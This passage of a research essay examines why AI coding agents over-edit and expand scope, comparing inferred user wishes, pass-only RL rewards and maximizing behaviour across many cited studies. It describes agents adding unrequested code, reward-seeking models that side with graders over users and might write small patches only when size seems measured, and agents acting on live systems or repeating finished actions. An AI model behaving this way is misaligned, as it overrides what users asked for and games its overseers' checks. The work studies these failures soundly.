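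The instruction had little effect on some models. GPT-5.4 without extended reasoning went only from 0.327 to 0.285, and its repairs added slightly more complexity than without it. On the full set of single-line bugs in *Precise Debugging Benchmark*, no model exceeded 72% precision even with the instruction, and GPT-5.1-Codex reached only 40%. These scores are lower than they would be on a random set of bugs, because the researchers had removed 1,838 programs that at least seven of the nine models repaired perfectly. But newer models also have this problem on a separate set with longer bugs, where GPT-5.5 had 61% precision and Claude Opus 4.7 had 78%.

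A model may also correctly infer that the user wants a small patch and still fail to identify which parts of its code are unnecessary. In Goel and colleagues' self-audit, models removed only about a third of their unneeded code. Correctly inferring what the user wanted would not have helped them remove the rest.

### Why a response to a prompt does not reveal the cause

Even if the preservation instruction had removed all the excess, it would not have shown why models over-edit without it. Post-training teaches models to follow instructions, so a model would probably write less when told to, whether it over-edits because training never penalized long patches or because it misjudged what the user wanted. The prompt experiments do show that models can often write smaller patches without losing accuracy, so inability is not the only reason they over-edit.

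A better test of the helpfulness prior would give no instruction about the size of the patch and change only the evidence about what the user wants. Researchers could present the shipping function as part of a prototype that the developer will delete on Friday, or as part of a live shop with thousands of customers. They could also vary the project's history by including or omitting tests with earlier fixes. None of the prompt experiments described here did this. If the first explanation is right, the agent should add fewer checks and tests to the prototype, and fewer tests to the project whose earlier fixes had none. If the patches were the same, the extras would look more like a fixed habit than an inference about the user.

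## Explanation two: training rewards leave the excess unpunished

An agent that adds the same checks to a throwaway prototype and to a live shop is following a habit. According to the second explanation, post-training never discouraged that habit. If the reward depends only on whether the tests pass, the ninety-line shipping patch earns as much as the one-character fix.

This explanation has a weak version and a strong one. In the weak version, the model learns to add extras from another source, such as the code in its pretraining data, and a reward based only on passing tests fails to remove them. In the strong version, training with that reward makes patches larger. Testing the strong version requires comparing the size of the same model's patches before and after this training.

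### Four attempts at one bug

Reinforcement learning on code often compares several attempts at the same task. A common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), gives each attempt an advantage:

A = (r − m) / s

Here r is the attempt's reward, m is the average reward in its group, and s is the standard deviation, which measures how widely the group's rewards are spread. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

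Suppose a model makes four attempts at the shipping bug. The first changes one character and passes the tests. The second also passes but rewrites part of the function. The other two fail. A pass-only reward gives the four attempts 1, 1, 0 and 0. The average and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so each passing attempt gets an advantage of +1 and training encourages both equally.

Zhu and colleagues used a reward that also depends on the size of the repair. A repair that passes gets 0.1 − e, where e is its excess edit distance, and one that fails gets −0.2. If e is 0 for the small repair and 0.2 for the bulky one, the average reward is −0.1 and the standard deviation is about 0.12.

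| Attempt | Pass-only reward | Advantage | Reward with size penalty | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small repair, passes | 1 | +1 | 0.1 | +1.63 |
| Bulky repair, passes | 1 | +1 | −0.1 | 0 |
| Fails | 0 | −1 | −0.2 | −0.82 |
| Fails | 0 | −1 | −0.2 | −0.82 |

The bulky repair works, but training no longer encourages it. Zhu and colleagues describe subtracting the group's average and don't mention dividing by the standard deviation. Without the division, the advantages would be +0.2, 0, −0.1 and −0.1, which are in the same order.

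The penalty is so strict that a passing repair with an excess above 0.3 earns less than a failed one. This would make little sense for a feature request, but it is easier to defend when every task has a known minimal fix.

The two rewards differ most when all four attempts pass. A pass-only reward then gives every attempt an advantage of zero, so the model learns nothing from the group. With a size penalty, smaller repairs still get higher advantages than larger ones. As a model gets better at a kind of task, a pass-only reward therefore has less influence on how it does the task.

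### When extra code pays

A pass-only reward can still favor bulky repairs if they pass more often. Suppose half of a model's attempts are small repairs, 60% of which pass, and half are bulky repairs, 80% of which pass. If a pass earns 1 and a failure earns 0, the average reward is 0.7. Small repairs average 0.1 below that and bulky ones 0.1 above it, so training shifts the model toward bulky repairs even though the reward doesn't measure size.

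Bulky repairs might pass more often because the agent can't see the tests that determine its reward. Suppose one of these hidden tests checks that the shipping function raises an error when the total is missing. The bug report doesn't mention missing totals, so the one-character fix fails and a patch with broad input checks passes. On most other tasks, no hidden test exercises such checks, so adding them doesn't lower the reward. Over thousands of tasks, a model could learn to add them everywhere.

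The DeepSWE results fit this account, since models that solved more of the tasks tended to leave more unneeded code. But Goel and colleagues found no such relationship on SWE-bench Verified, where hidden tests also decide the score.

Hidden tests can also penalize excess. For example, a patch that rejects negative totals will fail if the tests cover refunds. But tests catch only the damage they cover, and most of the unneeded code in the passing patches Goel and colleagues examined changed how the program behaved.

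If the training reward ignored the agent's test files, as SWE-bench grading does, adding tests would neither raise nor lower it. Writing a test could still raise the reward indirectly, by exposing a mistake in time for the agent to fix it. A neutral reward would also be consistent with the large differences between models in how often they add tests.

Some rewards come from people or models that grade the work. Direct comparisons of code repairs give little support to the idea that these graders prefer longer patches because they look more thorough. Zhu and colleagues showed three experienced developers 100 pairs of working repairs without saying which model wrote them. When a majority agreed, they judged the repair with less excess easier to review 94.8% of the time and more faithful to the original 96.9% of the time. In *PAFT* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2026), three annotators chose between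 two working patches for each of 50 Java bugs and mostly picked the one with the smaller edit distance.

Both studies, however, directed attention to the size of the edit. Zhu and colleagues asked about ease of review and faithfulness, and Yang and colleagues told their annotators to prefer patches without unnecessary changes. The results show that people can recognize a restrained patch when asked. A rater told only to pick the better answer might choose differently.

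Not every company uses a pass-only reward. Cursor, as described earlier, rewarded its model for succinctness and good engineering practice as well as correctness. Most makers of commercial models publish less about their rewards, so the best evidence comes from experiments on small open models.

### The same training with and without a size penalty

Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, on 4,141 short programs, each with one to ten planted bugs. The model wrote 16 repairs of each program. They then tested it on 400 programs with 20 types of bug that had not appeared in training, and repeated the experiment with different rewards.

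| Reward | Correct repairs | Excess distance |
|---|---|---|
| Passing the tests | 73.5% | 0.189 |
| Small edits | 77.5% | 0.070 |
| Passing the tests and small edits | 78.2% | 0.050 |

Adding the size penalty to the pass-only reward cut the excess by almost three quarters and raised the share of correct repairs, so most of the excess was evidently not needed for a correct repair. Rewarding only small edits worked surprisingly well because the researchers built tasks in which the smallest possible edit is usually the correct one. A fourth version, which also penalized complicated control flow, left an excess of 0.151, so a size penalty can lose much of its effect when combined with a poorly chosen measure.

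This is good evidence for the weak version of the explanation. Supporting the strong version would also require the untrained model's excess on the same test, which the paper's tables don't include. They include its excess on an easier test with one bug per program, which was 0.089. That figure isn't comparable with the pass-only model's 0.189 on the harder test, so it doesn't show that pass-only training doubled the excess. The model trained with the full reward also had about twice as much excess on the harder test (0.050) as its counterpart did on the easier one (0.024).

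If the untrained model's excess grew in the same proportion, it would be about 0.185 on the harder test, nearly the same as the excess after pass-only training. This is a rough estimate, because the researchers retrained the model for the easier test.

Another of their experiments supports this. They froze the model and trained only an adapter, a small set of added weights. With the smallest adapter, training on the full reward still left an excess of 0.166. That reward pushes the excess down, so the untrained model's excess was probably at least that high. Pass-only training therefore seems to have left the excess roughly where it was in this experiment.

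### Before and after pass-only training

Ke, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *QiMeng-PRepair*, tested models before and after training. They used the 3- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder on repairs in Python and in Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. To get enough training material, they had the models plant bugs in working programs. One training run used a pass-only reward, and another also penalized large edits.

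During pass-only training, the models repaired more programs but also changed more code, eventually more than 0.6 lines for every line in the buggy program. Ke and colleagues also measured the share of attempts that passed and changed no more code than the reference fix did. This share fell in three of the four settings, most sharply for the larger model in Verilog, where it dropped from 36.7% to 8.5%. It barely changed for the smaller model in Python, although the overall pass rate there rose from 53.8% to 80.5%.

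Dividing these shares by the pass rates shows what happened among the successful repairs alone:

| Successful repairs no larger than the reference fix | Before training | After pass-only training | After training with a size penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B model, Python | 63% | 43% | 86% |
| 7B model, Python | 70% | 53% | 90% |
| 3B model, Verilog | 74% | 39% | 71% |
| 7B model, Verilog | 64% | 12% | 99% |

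The proportion of small repairs fell in all four settings, the best evidence that pass-only training can create excess as well as leave it unpunished. The effect also carried over to a language outside the training. After pass-only training in Python, one model's share of small, correct repairs in Verilog fell from 36.4% to 10.9%, and its pass rate dropped by about eight percentage points.

Ke and colleagues think the models learned to make large changes that might happen to produce a correct program, without locating the bug. In one example, a function rounded halves toward zero instead of away from it. The fix was to swap the rounding on two lines. The model trained on the pass-only reward rewrote the function and got the negative halves wrong, while the model trained with a size penalty corrected the two lines.

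The training tasks may have encouraged rewriting. The Python programs came from LeetCode, a website of self-contained programming puzzles. It may be easier for a small model to solve such a puzzle from scratch than to find the mistake in an existing solution, but an agent can't rewrite a large repository from scratch.

Most of the large commercial models in Goel and colleagues' study left less unneeded code than people did on SWE-bench Verified, judged by the task tests. This also doesn't fit the strong version of the explanation. If pass-only training always inflated patches, these models should have left far more unneeded code than people. The models' makers may reward more than passing, or the growth that Ke and colleagues saw may not fully carry over to larger models and real projects.

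A small penalty was enough to reverse the growth. In the setup that worked best for the larger model in Python, a failed repair earned a reward of 0 and a correct one earned between 0.95 and 1, depending on its size relative to the other correct repairs. The penalty applied only when at least 80% of the attempts in a group had passed, so the model had to repair a program reliably before size affected the reward.

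GRPO divides by the spread of the rewards, so a penalty of at most 0.05 can still have a large effect. Suppose all four attempts pass and two are bulkier than the others. The rewards differ by about 0.02, but the small repairs get an advantage of +1 and the bulky ones −1, the same gap as between passing and failing under the pass-only reward. With the penalty, the pass rate was 1.5 percentage points lower than with pass-only training in one setting and higher in the other three.

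### Learning restraint from examples

A model can also learn to make small edits by imitating them. Zhu and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with three methods that use examples:

| Training method | Correct repairs | Excess distance | Change in general coding score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the known minimal fixes | 45.8% | −0.008 | −14.9 points |
| Copy the model's own smallest passing repairs | 78.0% | 0.107 | −6.9 points |
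| Prefer its smallest passing repair to its largest | 78.7% | 0.092 | −4.6 points |
| Reinforcement learning with a size penalty | 78.2% | 0.050 | +0.6 points |

These results are for bug types the model had not seen in training. On familiar types, the model that copied minimal fixes repaired 93.2% of programs, so it had mostly learned to undo those bugs. Its tiny excess on unfamiliar bugs is misleading because it was measured only on the minority of programs the model repaired.

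Yang and colleagues had more success with imitation. They trained three open models on 1,535 pairs of buggy and corrected programs and tested them on real bugs in Java projects. For Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, ordinary training on these pairs cut the average edit from 191 characters to 102. The researchers' own method, PAFT, gives double weight to the parts of the program that the model should copy unchanged. It cut the average edit to 69 characters and raised the share of successful attempts from 9.7% to 13.0%.

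PAFT also changes the order of the examples and includes the prompts in the training. A narrower comparison on another model, DeepSeek-Coder, isolates the double weighting, which reduced the average edit from 111 characters to 81. Asking the same model for "the minimal change" in the prompt left the average about the same as without training (149 characters against 143). Each average covers only the bugs that version could fix, so the averages don't compare exactly the same repairs.

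In Ke and colleagues' experiments, training on examples of corrected programs made all three models' edits smaller, while training that rewarded only passing tests made them larger. This is probably because a corrected program shows the model which lines to leave unchanged, and a test result does not.

Models do not seem to need much new skill to make small edits. When Zhu and colleagues used a larger adapter, the excess fell to 0.051, almost the same as when they trained the whole model. They conclude that minimal editing is a stylistic preference, which agrees with the finding that adding one clause to a prompt can change it.

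The preference also carried over to real Java bugs, although the training used only planted bugs in Python. The 4-billion-parameter model's excess fell from 0.114 to 0.060, while the share of bugs it fixed stayed about the same (7.4% before and 7.0% after). A 14-billion-parameter model's excess fell less, from 0.105 to 0.074. Both models fixed few of the bugs, so the excess figures come from a small set of repairs.

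### Penalizing size too much

A badly balanced penalty can teach a model to do too little. Zhong, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026), in *CROCODIL*, trained Olmo3 7B, another small open model, to make requested changes to functions in the programming language Rust. Their reward is the product of a test score and a size score:

size score = 1 / (1 + 0.33 × D / H)

D is the number of characters the model changed multiplied by the number of lines it changed, with 1 added to each number first. H is the same product for the developer's own edit. The test score gives 0.2 if the program builds, up to 0.4 for tests that passed before the edit, and up to 0.4 for tests that the edit should make pass.

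Training reduced the average edit size from 0.54 to 0.20 on functions written by a larger Qwen model. On this scale, 0 is the smallest edit that any tested version made and 1 is the largest. A strict prompt that listed what to leave alone had almost no effect (0.53). The trained model also passed all the tests slightly more often (19.1% vs. 16.9%).

However, the trained model returned about 20% of the functions unchanged, and it often failed to apply a renamed identifier throughout a function, even when that was the whole task. The formula helps to explain this, because an unchanged function can score higher than a correct but somewhat bulky edit. An unchanged function that still builds and passes its old tests scores about 0.6. A fully correct edit the same size as the developer's scores 0.75, but a correct edit with 50% more changed characters and lines scores only 0.57.

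Zhong and colleagues did not train a version of the model on the test score alone, so their experiment doesn't show how rewarding only passing tests would have affected it. Before training, Olmo3 renamed a variable from "tmp_dir" to "td" in another model's code while making an unrelated change. Neither hidden tests nor a guess about the user's wishes explains this rename well. Four of the five models in the study tended to change other models' code more than their own, which suggests that some over-editing comes from a model's preference for its own style.

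Reinforcement learning also depends on the model sometimes trying the better behavior. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) studied models in games where a familiar tool, a key, usually works but the evidence sometimes favors a hammer. Training improved the models' choices when they already switched tools fairly often, but when they rarely switched, it kept rewarding the key and cut the already small probability of choosing the hammer by a quarter to a half. Similarly, if a coding model adds tests to every attempt, a size penalty can favor the attempts with fewer tests, but training has no test-free attempt to reinforce.

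### Habit and pursuit

In all these experiments, the reward causes a habit. They don't show that the agent pursues reward, meaning that it adds code because it expects a grader to score the patch higher. The alignment researcher Alex Turner argued against assuming this in a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*. The training process uses reward to adjust the model, strengthening whatever computations led to a successful attempt. The model doesn't have to know about the reward or want it. If adding checks for missing values went along with success in training, the model may keep adding them in a project that nobody grades.

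Turner's argument does not rule out that some models learn to pursue reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), by Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI, defines a reward-seeker as a model that optimizes for what it believes the grader rewards. Changing that belief should change a reward-seeker's behavior. But a model told that graders like a certain coding style might also infer that users like it, and adopt the style to please them. The researchers therefore train the model on invented documents in which the grader's preference conflicts with that of the users or developers, and see which preference it follows.

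They applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. The later versions sided more with the grader. So reinforcement learning can lead a model to pursue reward to some extent, at least without safety training. The result doesn't show that o3, or any model on sale today, adds unrequested code for that reason.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., December 2026) offers a mathematical framework for how traits spread during training. It predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favors strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. Writing broad defensive code might be another such strategy, but this is an extrapolation. Moonshot AI's suggestion that training on long tasks explains Kimi K3's excess initiative is also a conjecture. Testing it would require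 training the same model with and without long tasks.

Højmark and colleagues' method could be adapted to scope expansion. Researchers would give an agent conflicting beliefs about whether the grader and the user prefer short or thorough patches, then ask it to fix the shipping bug. The possible causes predict different results:

| Cause of the extra code | Grader prefers short, user prefers thorough | Grader prefers thorough, user prefers short |
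|---|---|---|
| Fixed habit | Same patch | Same patch |
| Inferred wishes | Longer patch | Shorter patch |
| Pursuit of reward | Shorter patch | Longer patch |

The answer would affect the choice of remedy. If the excess is a habit, a size penalty in training should also reduce it in everyday use, as it did on Zhu and colleagues' Java bugs. An agent that pursues reward could instead learn to write short patches only when their size appears to be measured.

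## Does the agent behave like a maximizer?

An agent that writes code to satisfy a grader is maximizing its score. The third explanation for scope expansion is more general, because the agent might be maximizing its score, the user's approval or the chance that the fix works. Each objective would lead to different behavior, so researchers have to specify the objective before they can test the explanation.

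### Two rules for choosing

Suppose the agent can choose between several options, such as submitting the patch now, running another test or adding a feature. An option x can lead to various outcomes o, each with a probability P(o | x), and U(o) is the value the agent places on an outcome. The expected value of the option is

EU(x) = Σ P(o | x) × U(o),

summed over all the outcomes. A maximizer takes whichever available option has the highest expected value.

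In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), the economist Herbert Simon listed this among the classical rules of rational choice, but saw no evidence that people make such calculations in complicated situations. He proposed that they instead set an aspiration level, a payoff they regard as satisfactory, and take the first option that reaches it. Someone selling a house might accept an offer of $16,000 without waiting to see whether a later buyer would pay $25,000. Simon soon named this behavior satisficing.

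A satisficer with threshold t considers its options in some order and takes the first one for which

EU(x) ≥ t.

Simon's own rule is stricter, because it requires every possible outcome of the chosen option to be satisfactory. No agent could guarantee that for a patch, so the threshold here applies to the expected value.

The order in which a satisficer considers its options can decide which one it chooses. Simon's example is a chess player who has several ways to force checkmate and plays the first one found. An observer can't predict the move without knowing the order in which the player considers them. A coding agent's first option is usually the first draft it writes. If training has made broad input checks a habit, that draft will contain them, and a satisficer will submit it as long as it is good enough. A satisficing agent therefore won't necessarily write small patches.

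Simon suggests that people raise the threshold when satisfactory options are easy to find. A satisficer that raised its threshold after every success would be hard to distinguish from a maximizer, so the comparisons below assume a fixed threshold.

### Why a maximizer keeps working

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* describes an AI whose goal is to make at least one million paperclips. A person who had made a million would consider the job done. But the AI can't be certain it has counted correctly, so it makes more to reduce the tiny chance that it has fallen short.

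Soares (2017) makes the same argument in *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*, using a scene from the film *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron. The broom's objective is 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty, so extra water earns nothing. But the broom runs a program that searches for the action with the highest *expected* score. If it estimates a 99.9% chance that the cauldron is full and has resources left, it uses them to raise that chance a little further. It fetches more water in case the cauldron has a leak, or in case "full" means slightly above the brim.

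The broom goes wrong for two reasons. Its objective leaves out things Mickey cares about, such as keeping the workshop dry, and its program maximizes, so a small omission can have large effects. In the transcript of the talk, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published while Soares was its director, he says that people intuitively want such a system to "not try too hard" even when it has plenty of resources. In the shipping example, the objective would leave out the size of the patch. A maximizing agent would keep working after the fix very probably works, because passing tests are never complete proof.

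The broom maximizes because Mickey programmed it to choose the action with the highest expected score. A coding agent's harness has no step that compares the expected scores of different actions. Training may still have produced a model that behaves as if it were maximizing, but the broom example isn't evidence that it did.

### One fix, three agents

Suppose the agent has corrected the shipping comparison and estimates a 0.97 chance that the fix works. If success is worth 1 and failure 0, the expected value of submitting the patch is also 0.97. Another check would raise the chance to 0.98, while an unrequested feature would lower it to 0.96 because new code can break something.

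The check improves a patch only if it exposes a fault and the agent repairs it. Out of 100 such patches, three would be faulty. If the agent finds and repairs one of these this way, 98 patches work.

| Agent | Further check | Unrequested feature |
|---|---|---|
| Maximizer | Runs it | Leaves it out |
| Maximizer that pays for effort | Runs it if it costs less than 0.01 | Leaves it out |
| Satisficer with threshold 0.95 | Skips it, since 0.97 is enough | Has no reason to add it |

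The second agent subtracts a penalty for effort from the chance of success, so it measures both in the same unit. If a working fix is worth an hour of the developer's time, a 0.01 increase in the chance of success is worth 36 seconds, and the agent runs the check only if the penalty is less than that. Simon describes a similar calculation, in which payoff and search cost together determine an "optimal degree of persistence", but he doubts that people usually know these costs.

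The agents differ more when there are many checks to choose from. Suppose each new check exposes a third of the faults that remain. After n checks, the chance of success is

1 − 0.03 × (2/3)ⁿ.

The first check adds 0.010, the second about 0.007 and the third about 0.004. A pure maximizer continues until it runs out of checks or time, because every check adds something. The maximizer that accounts for effort stops after two if it subtracts 0.005 for the effort of each check, and the satisficer runs none.

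A maximizer that is penalized for effort could look like a satisficer to an outside observer. If each check carried a penalty of 0.02, both would stop at 0.97. Researchers could tell them apart by reducing the penalty, since only the maximizer would then resume checking.

The satisficer and the maximizer are easier to tell apart if the first draft already includes the feature. That draft has a 0.96 chance of success, which is above the satisficer's threshold, so the satisficer submits it. A maximizer would remove the feature to get back to 0.97, unless removing it took too much effort. An agent that maximizes task success should therefore trim risky extras from its own patch, which is the opposite of scope expansion.

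Maximizing task success can explain extra tests that the agent runs and learns from, but it can't explain features that the agent has reason to consider risky. It can sometimes explain added input checks. If the agent sees a 2% chance that the developer would count a crash on a missing total as a failed fix, and only a 1% chance that the new checks would break something, it would add the checks to improve its chances of success.

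In Goel and colleagues' study, the timing of code edits fits satisficing better than maximizing. Agents seldom changed their code once their tests passed, although much of their extra code still affected how the program behaved. Adding tests late looks more like maximizing, but an agent trying to be as sure as possible would also routinely check that a new test fails without the fix, and these agents rarely did.

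### A speculative addition that failed

Qiu and Gill (2026), in *Adversarial Review*, describe a case where an agent added something as a precaution and the patch failed. They ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Code with two helper agents, a reviewer that examines the plan or the code and a critic that challenges the review. The main agent makes changes once the reviewer and critic agree. Qiu and Gill compared this setup with Claude Code alone on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified.

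One task from Astropy, a Python library for astronomers, was to add an option called header_rows for writing tables in a particular text format. Working alone, the agent wrote a 24-line patch that passed the hidden tests. With the helpers, it wrote a 32-line patch that also removed an existing setting and added a method for reading tables, and that patch failed. According to the log, the method came from a question the reviewer asked during planning about what would happen if a user called read() separately. The critic didn't reject the question as outside the task, and the main agent wrote the code.

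Qiu and Gill judge that the issue did not require the extra changes. The two patches came from separate runs, so the addition didn't break a working fix, and some of the difference between the patches may be chance. The failing patch had two extra changes, and the case study doesn't separate their effects.

The failure that came with this addition is only weak evidence against maximizing, because a maximizer acts on its own estimates, which can be wrong. The reviewer's question raised the kind of doubt that keeps Soares's broom fetching water, and the main agent may have believed that the new method made the patch safer. One bad outcome isn't enough to tell a maximizer with poor judgment from an agent that acts on every suggestion. An agent that kept making a certain kind of addition after learning that it often fails would be stronger evidence against maximizing.

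The extra scrutiny raised the share of patches that passed from 71.6% for the agent alone to 75.2% with the helpers, a gain of 18 tasks. The review can also shrink a patch. On an issue in Matplotlib, a plotting library, the agent alone wrote 45 lines that treated a symptom and failed, while the agent with helpers removed the cause in about 20 lines and passed.

The agent used about 4.5 times as many tokens with the helpers. A maximizer that ignored effort would use them anyway, while one that weighed effort against results might save the review for difficult tasks. Qiu and Gill recommend something similar because they suspect that extra review makes over-editing more likely when an issue is narrow. However, the researchers had instructed the agent to follow the procedure, so the results show the effects of more review but can't tell us whether the agent would seek it out.

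### Stopping before the work is done

A maximizer should also finish the work the user did request. *Push Your Agent* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with tasks that have a countable target, such as finding 100 different items in a software project that match a description. A program checks each submission, and the run succeeds only if the agent reaches the full number. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and Codex CLI with GPT-5.4 completed many of the tasks with 50 items. With 100 items, they succeeded on only three of nine tasks in each test condition.

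If these agents were maximizing task success, they should have continued while they had steps left and items to find. An agent that stops at item 70 gives up a success it could have reached by continuing the same work. Stopping there is also hard to reconcile with a general drive to do more, since the agent leaves out work the user explicitly requested.

However, the success rate doesn't show how many failures came from stopping early, because an agent can also fail by submitting the same items repeatedly until it runs out of steps. Cai and colleagues separated these problems by running GPT models in simpler harnesses. In one of them, about two thirds of GPT-5.4's submissions were duplicates, and it completed 16.7% of the tasks. Blocking the agent from finishing early did not make it reliable on large targets. When the harness also kept a record of submitted items and pages already searched,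 the duplicates disappeared and the success rate rose to 77.8%.

Much of the problem was therefore poor record-keeping. An agent could be trying to reach the target and fail because it has lost track of what it has done, which weakens the evidence against maximizing. Some evidence remains, because agents such as Claude Code can normally write files, and an agent that took every useful action would keep its own list of submitted items.

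### Repeating work that is already done

The opposite mistake appears in *OptionWorld* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark outside coding. It tested six AI systems as personal assistants in simulated worlds that run for 60 days. Each world contains 24 matters that need attention, such as a paid insurance premium that the insurer still lists as unpaid.

Five of the systems used the same harness and handled 2,880 matters across all their runs. In 69 of these, the system tried to repeat an operation that the simulator had already accepted as complete. The simulator rejected 106 such attempts. In one run, Google's Gemini carried out an action on day 6, received confirmation on day 7, and then tried to reuse the same authorization on days 7, 9 and 13.

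This resembles the broom, which also continues after the job is almost certainly done. The first repeat could have been meant to guard against an error in the confirmation. But the simulator rejected the repeats, so continuing to retry was unlikely to achieve anything. Gemini also resolved only 30.7% of its matters, and an assistant maximizing the number resolved would have turned to the rest.

Zhang and colleagues interpret the repeats as a failure to mark a completed step as finished. Two details support this reading. Gemini accounted for 59 of the 69 cases, so the repeats seem particular to one model. Gemini also made the reverse mistake in another run, where it left an unfinished step undone. It tried to ask about a scheduling conflict on day 10, when the contact was unavailable. The relevant people were available again by day 15, a week before the deadline, but Gemini never tried again.

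A lot of activity is weak evidence of maximizing. In *OptionWorld*, Alibaba's Qwen made 12,553 tool calls and Anthropic's Fable made 8,049, but they resolved almost the same number of matters (206 and 208 of 576). More than 40% of Qwen's additional calls only reported risks or set up monitoring.

*Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) treats continuing after completion, stopping too early and repeating steps without reason as three separate kinds of agent failure. Its dataset doesn't show how common each one is, because the researchers inserted the failures deliberately. The distinction is useful here because the broom argument predicts only the first kind, and a loop in a log can easily be mistaken for extra diligence.

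### If the objective is a score or the user's approval

So far the objective has been task success. Some behavior that doesn't fit this objective may fit another.

Broad input checks can help an agent pass hidden tests, as described earlier. Documentation doesn't affect the test results, yet agents add it anyway. This is evidence against the idea that agents maximize their test scores while trying to limit effort. But they could still be maximizing their test scores without regard to effort. An agent that expects a person or another model to grade the patch might also add documentation to improve its score.

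The documentation, new features and confident closing messages are easier to explain if the agent maximizes user approval. But such an agent should stop making additions that the same user has just rejected, and the agent in the complaint on Cursor's forum didn't. It should also ask questions more often than Claude Code did in the SWE-chat logs, unless users dislike interruptions so much that asking would lose more approval than it gained.

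Perhaps the best evidence that agents don't maximize approval comes from Ji and colleagues' operations tasks, where agents acted almost as often when a mistake would affect shared or live systems as when the damage would stay contained. Users presumably mind a damaged live system far more than a damaged private copy, so an agent maximizing approval should have been much more careful with the live system. Agents could still be maximizing an objective that ignores damage, such as a simple pass mark, and stronger models might respond more to the stakes.

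A request to keep the original code can't show which of these objectives the agent is pursuing, because ignoring it would put task success, score and approval all at risk. The experiment proposed earlier, which gives the agent conflicting beliefs about what the grader and the user want, would at least distinguish pursuing score from pursuing approval.

### Whether anything could count against maximizing

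Each change of objective made some awkward evidence fit. If researchers could change the objective without limit, nothing could ever count against maximizing. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* (2018), shows how to find a suitable objective for any behavior at all. Let h be everything that has happened so far and a the next action. Then define

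U(h, a) = 1 if the agent would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

The agent scores 1 at every step and would score less for any other behavior, so it maximizes U. In this sense, an agent is a maximizer whether it writes ninety lines to fix the shipping bug, changes one character, or is broken and opens the same file forever.

Zambrano (2005) proved a related result in economics. If an analyst sees only a person's sequence of actions and knows nothing about their payoffs or beliefs, any sequence is consistent with maximizing expected utility.

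Shah was responding to coherence arguments, which hold that if an agent doesn't maximize expected utility, some other strategy would do better by the agent's own standards. Some people had concluded from these arguments that very capable AI systems must pursue goals in a dangerous way. Shah replies that every system can be described as a maximizer, so the description doesn't imply that a system pursues goals dangerously.

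The argument is correct, but the third explanation can still predict what an agent will do. A researcher has to know the agent's behavior before writing down Shah's U, so U can't predict anything. "The agent maximizes the chance that the fix works" can predict behavior if the researcher also specifies what the agent knows. In the worked case, it predicts before the run that the agent will do the check and leave out the feature. Zambrano's result supports this, since he found that how much the hypothesis predicts depends on what the analyst knows about the decision.

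*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts that Shah's argument is technically sound, but ties goal-directed behavior to whether modeling a system as a maximizer is useful. By that standard, calling a coding agent a maximizer is justified if it helps predict the next patch. Grace (2021) also replies to Shah, arguing in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that coherence arguments still give advanced AI a push toward pursuing goals. This could be true of future systems even if today's coding agents are not maximizers.

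Researchers can also look for inconsistent choices without knowing the objective. They could repeatedly show an agent pairs of finished patches for the shipping bug and ask which it would submit. If it prefers the one-line patch to the ten-line patch, the ten-line patch to the ninety-line patch, and the ninety-line patch to the one-line patch, no fixed ranking of the three can produce its choices. Shah's construction would still fit them, because it can assign a different value to the same patch each time the agent sees it. Researchers therefore have to decide in advance to treat each patch as the same option every time it appears.

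### Where the three explanations disagree

Many of the findings so far are consistent with all three explanations, but the experiments below would give different results depending on which one is right. The last column assumes that success means making the requested change work, and that the agent knows what it has been told.

| Change to the task | Inferred wishes | Unpunished habit | Maximizing task success |
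|---|---|---|---|
| The code is a prototype that the developer will soon delete | Fewer extras | Same extras | Same extras, if success has the same definition |
| The agent learns that the patch has passed final grading | Extras continue if the user seems to want them | Extras continue | Work stops |
| Further checks become more expensive | Little change | Little change | Fewer checks, if the agent pays for effort |
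| The agent learns that a certain kind of addition often breaks the program | Fewer, unless the user badly wants them | Same extras | The addition disappears |
| The user asks for 100 items and enough steps remain | Continues to 100 | May stop at a familiar length | Continues to 100 |

None of the studies described here ran any of the first four experiments on a coding agent. The repeats in *OptionWorld* come closest to the second, but they came from a different kind of task and may be record-keeping errors. The Astropy case has some bearing on the fourth, although nobody had told the agent that its addition was risky. Cai and colleagues ran something like the fifth. The failures at 100 items fit a habit better than the alternatives if the agents stopped early, but they are much weaker evidence if the agents had lost count.

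An agent could also combine two of these patterns, writing its first draft out of habit and submitting whatever is good enough. It would then add the same surplus code to the prototype as to a live shop. Making checks easier to run would make no difference, and the agent would stop once it learned the patch had passed. This combination matches the finding that most surplus code is already there when the tests first pass. It doesn't explain why agents often go on to write more tests, unless they treat those tests as part of a finished patch.

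The second experiment would be easy to build. When the agent's tests first pass, the harness could run the benchmark's hidden tests on the patch. In half the runs where the patch passes, the harness would send the agent a message that the result is final and later edits can't change it. In the other half, it would send no message. An agent that adds tests to be surer of success should add far fewer after receiving the message. If it adds just as many, the tests must have some other purpose or none, and the prototype comparison could then help show whether the agent adds them out of habit or because it guesses the developer wants them.
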